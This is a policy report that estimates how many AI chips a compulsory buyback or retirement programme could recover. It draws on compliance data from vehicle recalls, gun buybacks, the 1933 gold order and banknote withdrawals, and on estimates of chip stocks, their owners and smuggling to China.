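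Proof of removal is much stronger here than in the Huawei programme. A government team takes the radioactive source away, the Department of Energy becomes its legal owner, and a signed form records the transfer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses radioactive materials, also runs a national system that records each major step in the handling of a large source. An owner who wanted to hide a machine would have to deceive both the regulator and the collection team.

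### Whether organisations comply more fully than individuals

Coverage rates alone do not show that organisations comply better than consumers. Australia's Takata recall (perhaps 93% to 96%) and the American Note7 recall (97%) both had higher coverage than the replacement of blood irradiators (89%) and far higher coverage than the carriers' projects (42%).

Organisations differ from individuals more clearly in why they fall short. Many car owners never received the letter, and many gun owners seem to have decided to keep quiet. The carriers and hospitals were in regular contact with the agencies, and they reported problems with money, equipment and keeping services running. A government can solve such problems by spending more and waiting longer, and in these cases it had to do both. The caesium programme took about a decade to reach 89%, whereas New Zealand's gun buyback was over in six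 months.

The organisations in these programmes were also few and easy to find. Officials could deal by name with the holders of 436 blood irradiators, the carriers behind 126 applications or 35 British operators. In 2025 NNSA worked with 60 sites, a pace that would be far too slow for a programme with tens of thousands of owners. The American owners had also volunteered, so the figures would include few, if any, firms determined to keep their equipment.

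The type of owner can't fully explain replacement rates, which differed widely within the caesium programme. By July 2025, 91% of blood irradiators were gone or under contract but only 61% of research irradiators, although both belong to institutions and NNSA made the same offer for both. Congress set a target date only for the blood machines, and researchers have more reason to worry that X-rays will change their experimental results. Even so, the University of California decided to replace more than 90% of its irradiators, most of which it used for research.

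Organisations do much worse at retiring equipment when nobody has a list of it and there is nowhere to send it. Oil and gas companies examine rock by lowering devices into boreholes that contain sources of radioactive americium-241. These sources are usually too small for the national tracking system. NNSA estimates that the United States has as many as 1,000 of foreign origin. According to GAO, hundreds of these have probably reached the end of their working lives, and no disposal site can take them. Companies sell them to one another, and the serial numbers wear off. Regulators struggle to determine how many are no longer in use.

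The tracking threshold may even have encouraged firms to stay below it. GAO cites a 2008 finding by the National Academy of Sciences that several oilfield companies had considered redesigning their tools to use sources just below the level that triggered stricter security rules. A chip programme that covered only chips above a certain performance level would give designers and buyers a similar reason to stay just under the limit.

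## What drove compliance across the cases

Compliance ranged from nearly all of India's cancelled banknotes to perhaps a few per cent of the guns subject to some American registration orders. No two programmes differ in only one respect, so any explanation rests on imperfect comparisons. Some of the better comparisons come from Volkswagen, which made very different offers to owners of similar cars.

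In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained secret software for cheating emissions tests. Most American owners could sell the car back for its estimated value plus $5,100 to $10,000, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Consumers Received $9.8 Billion in Volkswagen Diesel Settlements* (2020). In Europe, Volkswagen recalled the cars for a free software update, and Carsales reported that Germany made its recall compulsory.

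| Case | Coverage | Denominator | Payment against value | Ownership records | Penalty on owners | Use if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls | 61–66% | Good | Free repair | State registers, often outdated | None | Full, with the fault |
| Takata, US | About 79% | Good | Free repair | State registers, often outdated | None | Full, with the fault |
| Takata, Australia | 93–96% | Good | Free repair, loan car | State registers | Loss of registration | Illegal on roads once unregistered |
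| US household products | 6–50% of units with consumers | Sales known, survivors guessed | Repair, replacement or refund | Usually none | None | Full, with the fault |
| Galaxy Note7, US | 97% | Very good | Full refund, often with a bonus | Phone carriers | Flight ban | None after the last update |
| Volkswagen diesels, US | Over 88% | Good | Above value | State registers | None | Full |
| Volkswagen diesels, Germany | About 100% | Good | Free update | National register | Loss of registration possible | Full while registered |
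| Handguns, Great Britain | About 81% of lawful guns | Good for lawful guns | Roughly market value | Every lawful gun | Prison; police could check | Only in secret |
| Guns, Australia, 1996–97 | Unknown | Poor | Listed price | Some states | Varied by state | Only in secret |
| Guns, New Zealand | 35–100%; 67% of recorded guns | Poor, except for recorded guns | 25–95% of listed price | Military-style guns only | Prison; unrecorded guns hard to find | Only in secret |
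| Guns, Canada | Perhaps 38–44% | Poor | Set price | Some types | Suspended | Only in secret |
| US gun registration orders | 2–42%, all disputed | Very poor | None, but owners keep the gun | Few | Criminal; rarely enforced | Nearly full |
| US gold coin, 1933–34 | 50–59% | Fairly good | 100%, falling to 63% | About 5,000 names | Prison; rarely enforced | Full, and rising in price |
| India's cancelled notes | 99.3% | Nearly exact | Face value | None | Total loss of value | None |
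| Deutsche Mark notes | 96–98% | Nearly exact | Face value | None | None | Exchange only |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment, US | 42% of projects; equipment unknown | Good for applicants | About 40% of costs, later all | Applicants' inventories | Repayment of subsidy | Full, but without federal subsidy |
| Blood irradiators, US | 89% | Good | Free removal, half of a replacement | Licences | None | Full |

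The Canadian figure is among the least reliable, because it is an estimate of the number of guns collected, divided by official targets. In October, Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) cited records showing that owners had surrendered 41%.

### An owner's decision

Suppose an owner cares only about money and knows what his options are. Surrender pays when

P + R > K − qS

This is the rule used for gold. K is still the value of keeping the item, but P is now the payment minus the trouble of handing it in. R is the value of any replacement to the owner, and the expected penalty is the probability of detection, q, times the sanction, S.

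Take an item worth $10,000 to its owner, who gets no replacement.

| Offer | Payment | Value if kept | Expected penalty | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above market, voluntary | $12,000 | $10,000 | None | Surrender, by $2,000 |
| Below market, owner not on record | $6,000 | $10,000 | 2% × $20,000 = $400 | Keeping it, by $3,600 |
| Below market, owner on record | $6,000 | $10,000 | 50% × $20,000 = $10,000 | Surrender, by $6,000 |
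| Remote disabling that always works | $2,000 | $0 | None | Surrender, by $2,000 |
| Remote disabling with a 50% chance of evasion | $2,000 | $5,000 | None | Keeping it, by $3,000 |

With the $6,000 offer, an owner gains by surrendering the item only if the chance of detection is above 20%. If the police would also confiscate the item, the sanction is $30,000 and the threshold falls to about 13%. Adding a replacement worth $5,000 to the owner would make surrender worthwhile even without a penalty.

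Owners may also doubt that they will get the payment or face the sanction. The Government of Canada's *Firearms Buyback Program* described compensation as "subject to availability of program funds". For an owner who thought he had an 80% chance of being paid, a $6,000 offer had an expected value of $4,800. The Canadian penalty depends on the Supreme Court. *Legal battle over federal firearms ban heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (Bronskill, 2026) reports that the court scheduled hearings on the 2020 ban for November 9 and 10, after two lower courts had upheld it. Owners who didn't declare their guns will keep them if the court strikes down the ban, but if the court upholds it, they have already missed the payment.

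### Owners who don't make this calculation

Many owners never compare the two sides because they never hear of the programme or forget about it. Suppose 70% of owners hear about an offer, 95% of those would gain by accepting, and 90% of those do accept. Coverage is then 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 60%. Even if the payment were high enough that every informed owner would gain by accepting, coverage would rise only to 63%.

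CPSC's 2012 study of crib and stroller recalls suggests that most users who don't comply with a recall never contact the firm. The study found that, on average, about 25% of the people believed to be using the products contacted the firm, and the correction rate among products still in use was about 20%. If these averages are comparable, about three-quarters of users dropped out before making contact and relatively few afterwards. In the Takata recalls, too, most owners agreed to a repair once a canvasser found them.

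People who object on principle are harder to win over. According to Blacklock's Reporter, most of the Canadian owners in question did not see themselves or their peers as a major factor in gun crime. Such an owner may see even a fair price as payment for an injustice. The Office of the Auditor-General describes how New Zealand's police planned for such differences by writing 20 "personas", including a "sentimentalist" attached to several valuable guns. In the model, sentiment and principle raise K, though for some owners no payment would be enough.

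Other people comply without being paid. Of the guns New Zealand had collected by December 21, 2019, 8.7% came in under the amnesty, which offered no compensation. Their owners may have feared prosecution or simply wanted to be rid of the guns.

### Payment and the value of the item

Volkswagen's American settlement is the best evidence that a generous price works. *Federal Trade Commission's Final Status Report on Consumer Compensation* (2020), from the US consumer protection agency, found that Volkswagen and its Porsche brand made payments on more than 88% of some 550,000 vehicles. Most owners could either give up the car or keep it, have it modified and still receive compensation. Of those who had this choice and completed a claim, 86.2% gave the car up. Both offers came from the same company at the same time, so differences in publicity or record-keeping can't explain the result, though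 distrust of a car they had been deceived about might.

By January 2021, Volkswagen had updated 83% of the 7.8 million cars in Europe with the engine at the centre of the scandal, according to the European Commission's *State of play of the recall actions related to NOx emissions* (2021). Excluding Germany, the rate was about 76%. So the American offer did better than a free update that gave owners little, but not as well as Germany's compulsory recall. The comparison between continents is confounded because the American settlement also required thorough notice and tight claims deadlines, and Volkswagen had to pay more if it dealt with less than 85% of the 2.0-litre cars (FTC).

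New South Wales may soon provide a cleaner test of whether price affects compliance. Its buyback took in 1,949 guns in the first month, and owners applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The present phase pays at most A$1,000 per gun, and a second, starting in early 2027, will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns. If owners hand in the more valuable guns only in the second phase, price will be the obvious explanation, although owners who know about the higher payment have a strong reason to wait for it.

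High value can push returns in either direction. Let V be the item's price when sound, a the fraction of V that the programme pays, b the fraction it is still worth to its owner, and c the trouble of returning it. Leaving penalties aside, the owner gains

(a − b)V − c

A full refund for a faulty product is worth more than the product itself, and the gap grows with the price, so owners of expensive products have more reason to return them. If a fault halves the usefulness of a $20 toaster and returning it takes $20 worth of time, the owner loses $10 by claiming the refund. With the same fault and the same time spent, the owner of an $800 phone gains $380. This fits the low response to recalls of cheap goods and the high response to the Note7 recall, though expensive goods are also easier to trace to their buyers.

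If a is less than b, the shortfall grows with V. If the payment is 60% of value, the owner of a working $1,000 gun loses $400 by handing it in, and the owner of a working $30,000 machine loses $12,000. An expected penalty of $1,000 would be enough to persuade the first owner to comply but not the second. The same effect appeared with gold, because the maximum fine was fixed while the profit from hoarding grew with the hoard. AI chips would resemble the machine and the gold, so a payment set somewhat too low could reduce coverage far more in a chip programme than in a phone recall.

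### Registration and direct contact

New Zealand's gun buyback can't show how much registration helped, because nobody knows what share of unrecorded guns was handed in. Police also telephoned the recorded owners, so the effect of being on a list can't be separated from the effect of getting a call. Australia's airbag recall gives clearer evidence. Suppliers had far more success with vehicles they could trace to a particular state than with the rest, though scrapped cars account for some of the difference.

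Registration doesn't guarantee compliance. Participants at a meeting summarised by CPSC thought that vehicle registration gave NHTSA an advantage, but they put the effectiveness of its recalls at only about 72%. Registration isn't always necessary either, since India recovered nearly all its cancelled notes without knowing who held them. A register seems to help by giving officials an address and by raising the owner's estimate of q, though the higher estimate matters only if there is a penalty.

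Registria (2018), which sells product registration to manufacturers, calls the gap in compliance between consumer recalls announced by press release and those using direct notice a "clear and significant effect" of the notification method. Differences between the products could explain much of that gap, so the child car seat cards and the Takata canvassing are better evidence that direct contact helps. The size of the effect is unknown, and contact should help less when an owner already knows about the programme and has decided to keep the item.

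### Compulsion and penalties

German emissions recalls allow a comparison of compulsory and voluntary campaigns in one country. These are the shares of vehicles updated by January 2021 in the European Commission's data:

| Vehicles in Germany | Compulsory | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Audi, several larger models | 93% of 138,180 | 18% of 326,724 |
| BMW | 90% of 3,606 | 56% of 70,949 |
| Mercedes cars | 73% of 201,144 | 62% of 704,930 |

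Compulsion appears to have had a large effect for Audi and a modest one for Mercedes. But the compulsory and voluntary campaigns covered different models, and the Commission gives no starting dates, so some of the voluntary ones may have been running for less time. Some compulsory campaigns also did worse than voluntary ones. Mazda updated 95% of 74,603 cars in a voluntary campaign, whereas Subaru reached 73% in a compulsory one, and one compulsory recall of 16,692 Volkswagens had reached only 23%.

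Differences between countries are even harder to interpret. *Western Europeans more seduced than their Eastern neighbours by Volkswagen diesel "fix"* (European Data Journalism Network, 2018) reports that the highest rates in early 2018 were in countries with compulsory recalls, but that some countries with voluntary recalls did better than some with compulsory ones. Germany was at 91% and Romania at 30%, and three years later Romania had reached only 44%. A consumer group's spokesman could not readily explain the divide between east and west, but pointed to a survey in which most of the countries with the lowest trust in retailers were eastern. Trust could matter for a chip programme too, since owners would have to believe that they would be paid and that handing in one chip wouldn't invite a search for others.

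There is very little evidence that long prison sentences improve compliance. Gold hoarders faced up to ten years in prison and Connecticut's gun owners faced a felony charge, but the authorities rarely looked for either. Britain combined a long sentence with a list of every lawful handgun and recovered about 81%. These cases fit the model, in which a sentence deters nobody if the chance of detection, q, is close to zero, but no two cases have the same chance of detection and differ only in the sentence.

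Governments can also put the penalty on the supplier, as Australia did with Takata and the American settlement did with Volkswagen. Coverage was high in both cases. Suppliers can't force owners to comply, but a supplier facing a penalty has reason to find them and make compliance easy.

### Delay and loss of use

Vehicle recall completion rates were lower when repairs took longer to become available. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives rates of 67% when a repair was available within 60 days and 45% when it took a year. NHTSA has also published another version of the study, which gives roughly 80% and 50%. The version with the lower figures is probably the corrected one, because it prints the rates for older cars in the right order, so the gap is probably about 22 points rather than 30.

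Delay is the driver with the most data, covering thousands of recalls, and NHTSA kept it in its statistical model as one of three useful predictors. But delay may predict repair rates without causing them. Mercedes-Benz fixed 70.2% of the vehicles in its other recalls and only 12.2% in its Takata recalls, which combined late parts, old cars and huge numbers of vehicles. Honda's gap was much smaller. In January 2026, NHTSA officials told GAO that the first steps of their research into what influences repairs were almost complete, so better evidence may come.

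The Note7 is the usual example of loss of use driving compliance, but some accounts exaggerate the effect. PhoneArena's *Over 96% of recalled Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned* says Samsung had about 85% of the phones back before it issued the December update, which would leave 11 points to attribute to the update. But Samsung reported more than 93% on the day it announced that update. Reuters' *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016) reported on September 27, weeks before the American charging limit, that most of the first phones in South Korea and the United States had already come back.

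Currency recalls give firmer evidence. The same American order covered both gold coin and gold certificates, and holders returned far more of the certificates, which were worth only their face value. But India's ₹2,000 notes, which were withdrawn but not cancelled, came back almost as fully as the notes it did cancel. So a programme doesn't have to make an item worthless if it pays the item's full value and makes surrender easy. When the payment is too low, compliance depends heavily on what the owner can still do with the item.

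### What an AI chip shares with the other items

No retirement programme for AI chips exists, so these comparisons are inferences. Like a car, a chip has a known manufacturer and a first buyer recorded on an invoice, and it becomes harder to trace with each resale. But a chip's owner has no registration to renew, and a retirement programme would not offer a repair the owner wants.

Like phones, AI chips are expensive electronics that software can restrict, but most AI chips now in use have no remote off switch, and their owners control the machines that house them. A full refund also leaves the owner of a faulty phone better off, whereas a chip owner would be giving up hardware that works.

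Unmonitored AI chips are more like banned guns. Both still work, and their lawful owners bought them in good faith and can hide them. A gun can still serve its owner's purpose after twenty years in a cupboard, but hiding chips is a greater burden because a large cluster needs a lot of electricity and its owner needs customers.

Gold coin is the case most like AI chips in terms of value. Buyers abroad will pay for a chip regardless of what the government says it is worth, and removing many chips from the market could raise the price of the rest. A payment fixed at the start could then fall below market value, much as the official gold price did in 1933. Unlike gold, a chip loses value as better ones appear, so an owner who hides one and waits may end up with very little, unless the programme also stops new chips from being made.

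An AI chip is very unlike a banknote because its value doesn't depend on an issuer's promise. A chip that needed a regularly renewed licence to run would be much more like a banknote.

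## How many AI chips exist, who holds them and what they are worth

By the end of 2025, makers had sold AI chips with the combined capacity of about 20 million H100s, and the total now is probably around 50 million. These estimates are less precise than the Indian central bank's count of its banknotes, but much better than the New Zealand police's estimates of banned guns. Five American companies hold about 71% of the capacity, so ownership is far more concentrated than in any of the consumer cases.

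### Counting chips from revenue

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps open databases on AI. Chip makers don't consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch works backwards from their accounts. For each type of chip,

chips sold = revenue × share of revenue from that chip / average price

Chip sales can be estimated from a maker's revenue, the share of it that comes from a given chip, and that chip's price. If a maker has $30 billion in revenue in a quarter and 60% of it comes from a chip priced at $40,000, it sold 450,000 of those chips. If the price was $44,000, it sold about 409,000. Revenue is the most reliable of the three inputs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains that Nvidia doesn't consistently break its sales down by chip, so Epoch infers the split from remarks in earnings reports. Prices come largely from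 analysts and the press.

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit operations per second. An A100 counts as about 0.3, the TPUv7, which Google designed for itself, as 2.3, and one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as roughly 2.5. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Epoch is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

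The conversion to H100-equivalents uses chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. Epoch has since built an index of capacity for AI agents' work that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations, so H100-equivalents may understate how much the newest chips add.

The 20 million figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. It estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running at the time, because chips can take months to enter use after delivery.

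Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists these shipments:

| Maker | Shipped, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

These five makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents that quarter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, makers added about 22 million by the end of September and will have added another 7 or 8 million by early December, which gives the total of around 50 million. Two other figures fit this extrapolation. If Epoch's 2.6-fold growth refers to the whole stock, the 16 million of September 2025 became about 42 million a year later, which matches the extrapolation. Epoch AI's *AI chips*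 puts shipments of Google's chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, which is roughly Google's earlier share of the total.

The number of physical chips is less certain. At the end of 2025, the chips held by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, averaged about 1.6 H100-equivalents each. If its fleet was typical, the world had about 12 million chips then. Newer chips count for about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, so 2026 would have added about 12 million more, for a total of perhaps 24 million, though that could easily be wrong by a third.

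### Generations and countries

Old chips make up a large share of the chip count but a much smaller share of computing capacity. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had 520,000 chips. The 249,000 it bought in 2023 and 2024 made up 48% of that count and about 29% of its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the worldwide stock tripled during 2025, so chips sold before then amount to about 7 million H100-equivalents, or 13% to 14% of today's total.

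A100s, which Nvidia's monitoring software doesn't support, are now a small share of the AI chips that anyone can track. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 460,904 Hopper chips and 41,208 A100s in known clusters. Those clusters are mostly large, so the count would miss A100s that universities and small firms bought a few at a time. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the B300, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, brought in most of the company's AI revenue, while the H100 brought in less than 10%.

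Epoch uses customs records to find out which countries the chips go to, which is possible because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Since 2022, about 72% of capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026) adds in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the chips. The average chip in China therefore has about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere. Huawei won't change this soon, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that it will produce less than 4% as much capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

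### Who owns them

Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers bring in about half its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides that half among named companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. It also corrects for bulk discounts. If big buyers have a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than others, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of

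(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

With half the market and a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.2 million | 71% |
| Chinese buyers, legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.2 million | 6% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| Chinese buyers, smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 3% |
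| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 2.5 million | 13% |

The first share comes from Epoch AI and was 63% in early 2024. The last row is what remains of the 20 million. Dozens of smaller cloud firms may own most of it. It also includes universities, ordinary businesses, firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, and national computing projects, which companies usually own even when governments sponsor them. Epoch has no breakdown of these holdings. Individuals probably hold very little of the capacity in the table, because it covers only dedicated AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars, and excludes the gaming cards that hobbyists use.

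Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* stresses that owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies. In December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million of its parent company's, though the figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. A surrender order addressed to owners would reach a handful of cloud companies first and would affect the laboratories that depend on those chips through their rental contracts.

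### How many chips smugglers took to China

CSET's interview with Feldgoise cites an estimate, without naming its source, that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That is close to the median estimate of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1,086,000. In computing capacity, Epoch AI's estimate is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

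Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts with the roughly 157,000 chips reported missing in indictments and press investigations, most of them in two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch reduces the count for both cases because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then divides the total by the share of smuggling it thinks has been exposed.

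That share is mostly a guess. Epoch's central value is 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion, and its range is 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%). If investigators had found 100,000 chips, the total would be 125,000 at a share of 80% and 1 million at 10%.

The second method starts from the Chinese grey market, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it estimates 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then raises the total to account for buyers who arrange their own imports.

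The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. The similar results are reassuring, but the methods aren't fully independent because they share some cases. Epoch combined them by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the interval. This is justified only if the two methods' errors tend to cancel out, so the published range is probably too narrow.

Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling but doesn't establish how many chips were involved. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers also found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and likely unreliable. Separately, trade records show that China recorded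 $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips at the roughly $31,000 per chip in the Supermicro case, if all the servers were for AI.

### What sellers know about buyers

Nvidia often sells through server makers, but it knows its biggest customers well enough to tell investors what share of its chips will end up with the largest cloud companies. Those companies know what they have installed. CoreWeave told American regulators that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, which let Epoch use the power per chip to check the mix of chips.

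Chips become much harder to trace as they are resold. A reseller knows who bought from him but may have no idea who has the chip two sales later. Inspections are of limited help. A broker told reporters that a $120 million order had triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch still lists the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

The US export regulator has no complete list either. According to Tavenner, it relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, company disclosures and checks abroad. A chip register built from invoices would therefore be nearly complete for the five largest owners but poor for the remaining 13%, where second-hand sales matter most. These estimates also leave out Nvidia's $21 billion of unsold inventory at the end of 2025, which the company can count exactly.

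### What an H100 is worth to its owner

An owner who rents out a chip should refuse any payment below what the chip would still earn. If p is the hourly rent, u the share of hours rented, g the yearly fall in rent, C the yearly running cost, r the discount rate and T the years of life left, that is

V = Σ [8,760 × u × p × (1 − g)^(t−1) − C] / (1 + r)^t, summed from t = 1 to T

Epoch assumed that in 2025 an H100 rented for $2 an hour and a Blackwell chip for $3, and that chips were rented 80% of the time. Those assumptions implied revenue of $4.93 billion for CoreWeave, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion. They are therefore reasonable for 2025, though rents may have changed since.

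At $2 an hour an H100 brings in about $14,000 a year. With its share of the server it draws 1,472 watts, which costs about $1,300 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose cooling, space, staff and repairs bring running costs to $4,000, rents fall 20% a year and the owner discounts future income at 10%. The last three numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. The chip's reservation value is then:

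| Rent now | 2 years left | 3 years left | 5 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 an hour | $4,100 | $4,400 | $4,400 |
| $2 an hour | $15,100 | $18,800 | $22,100 |
| $3 an hour | $26,100 | $33,200 | $40,700 |

Halving the rent cuts the three-year value by more than three-quarters, because running costs stay the same. Halving utilisation has almost the same effect. An H100 that is busy 80% of the time could be worth $18,800 to its owner, while an identical one busy 40% of the time is worth about $4,400, or slightly more because it uses less electricity.

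If owners were paid by capacity, a price per H100-equivalent that was just enough for Blackwell owners would be too low for H100 owners, judging by rent alone. A Blackwell chip rents for $3 an hour and provides 2.5 H100-equivalents, or $1.20 an hour for each, whereas an H100 rents for $2 an hour.

What a chip earns sets the owner's minimum price only if he can't sell it for more. Epoch puts the price of a new chip in 2025 at $30,000 to $40,000 or more. One Chinese dealer sold 4,800 smuggled chips for $230 million, about $48,000 each, when the manufacturer would have charged $180 million. Used chips would sell for less, and these prices date from 2024 and 2025, but an owner with access to such a market would want far more than $18,800. An owner with a half-empty data centre might too, since he would still have to pay for the building and its power connection after the chips had gone.

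### How long chips stay in service

Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals. It says AI hardware generally lasts several years, though exactly how long is controversial, and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still working. It assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 mostly weaker 2022 chips in 2023, but that the company will retire none in 2026 because demand for older generations is still strong.

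Breakdowns alone would clear the stock slowly. If 5% of chips failed each year and nobody repaired them, 81% would still work after four years. At 10% a year, 66% would. (Neither rate is a measurement.)

Owners may retire chips sooner for economic reasons. In the example above, an H100 renting for $2 today stops covering its running costs in the seventh year from now, and one renting for $1 stops in the fourth. A shortage of electricity would bring the date forward. By Epoch's figures, a Blackwell chip does about 77% more work per watt than an H100, so an owner who can't get more power gains by replacing H100s with Blackwells. But he would probably sell the old chips to someone with cheaper power, so they would stay in use with an owner who is harder to find.

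### Restricting chips already sold

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Makers sign it cryptographically, and a chip that checks the signature will refuse firmware from anyone else. In principle, a maker could release a version that slows the chip down or stops it working unless its licence is renewed. What such an update could do depends on the hardware already in the chip. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute argues from Nvidia's documents that the key needed for location checks is already in Nvidia's processors. IAPS estimated that switching on such checks could take as little as six months, while sceptics point out that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

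The owner still has to install the update. Samsung could disable the Note7 because phone carriers sent the software over networks they controlled. In a data centre, the owner controls the network and can keep the maker's servers from reaching the chips. If the owner does nothing, the old firmware keeps working. Nvidia's location service was also opt-in, as an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner noted, until the new rule for overseas neoclouds.

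Firmware restrictions would work best on the owners who were already easiest to find. Chipmakers can make repairs, technical support and new software conditional on installing the update, and a large cloud company can hardly manage without those. If the chip also blocks a return to older firmware, one installation may be enough to make the restrictions permanent. But a smuggler's customer has no warranty to lose, and old software will run old models indefinitely.

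## What coverage a chip retirement programme could reach

A compulsory buyback that paid market price could probably reach 85% to 90% of the world's AI computing capacity even if China stayed out. No government has tried this with chips, so that figure and the other coverage rates for chips below are inferred from cars, guns, gold and telecoms equipment. Coverage would depend mostly on which countries took part and what five companies did.

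### The model with round numbers

Divide the installed base into groups of owners. If a group holds a share w of the computing capacity and a fraction c of that capacity complies, total coverage is the sum over all the groups:

C = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄

| Owners | Share (w) | Compliance (c) | Contribution | Nearest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cloud companies | 70% | 98–100% | 68.6–70.0 points | Volkswagen's compulsory recall in Germany, about 100% |
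| Other firms that officials can trace | 20% | 85–95% | 17.0–19.0 points | US blood irradiators, 89%; Takata in Australia, 93–96% |
| Owners who are hard to trace | 7% | 60–85% | 4.2–6.0 points | New Zealand's recorded guns, 67%; British handguns, 81% |
| Holders of smuggled chips | 3% | 5–30% | 0.2–0.9 points | Australia's 2017 gun amnesty, 22% at most |
| Total | 100% | | 90–96% | |

The first row contributes most of the total and has the weakest precedent, because German drivers only had to accept a free software update, whereas a cloud company would be giving up its main source of income. Coverage could still reach 98% or more because the largest owners are listed companies with enormous buildings, and inspectors could count the chips inside. But BT missed a deadline for removing Huawei equipment, so 98% is more plausible as an eventual rate than as the rate on the day the programme ends.

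The third row's estimate may be too high. New Zealand's 67% is for guns on a police list, but a small firm that bought used chips from a reseller is more like the owner of an unlisted gun.

### Current ownership shares

Epoch AI's ownership estimates for the end of 2025 can replace the round numbers, but they leave 13% of capacity with unnamed smaller owners. These include government-backed "sovereign AI" projects, which Epoch AI puts at around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Suppose, as a guess, that officials could use sales records to trace the owners of 8 of those 13 percentage points but would struggle to trace the owners of the other 5.

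The shares become 71% for the five largest American companies, 15% for other traceable firms (including CoreWeave and xAI), 5% for hard-to-trace owners, 6% for lawful Chinese owners and 3% for smuggled chips. If the lawful Chinese owners complied at the same rate as other traceable firms, coverage would be 91–96%, almost the same as with the round numbers.

But that result requires China to take part. Without China, the programme could reach 91% of the world's capacity. Epoch's customs data give nearly the same figure, 90%. An older source, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), attributed 15% of the performance in its sample to China, which would lower the reachable share to 85%. Measured by number of chips instead of capacity, the reachable share is only about 82%, because chips in China are weaker on average.

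A Chinese firm with smuggled H100s also has little need for an amnesty at home, because, as Epoch AI notes, selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China. If Beijing joined the programme and ordered firms to surrender their chips, these holders might comply at about the same rate as others, and the 5–30% range would be too low. If Beijing stayed out, their compliance rate would be close to zero.

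### Three programmes compared

The compliance rates above suit a well-run compulsory buyback. Two other designs give quite different results:

- In a voluntary trade-in, the government offers a chip that outsiders can monitor in exchange for an old one, and owners can refuse.
- In a compulsory buyback, owners must sell at market price, and the government has a register and can inspect.
- In a surrender order without a register, owners must hand in their chips at a fixed price below the market.

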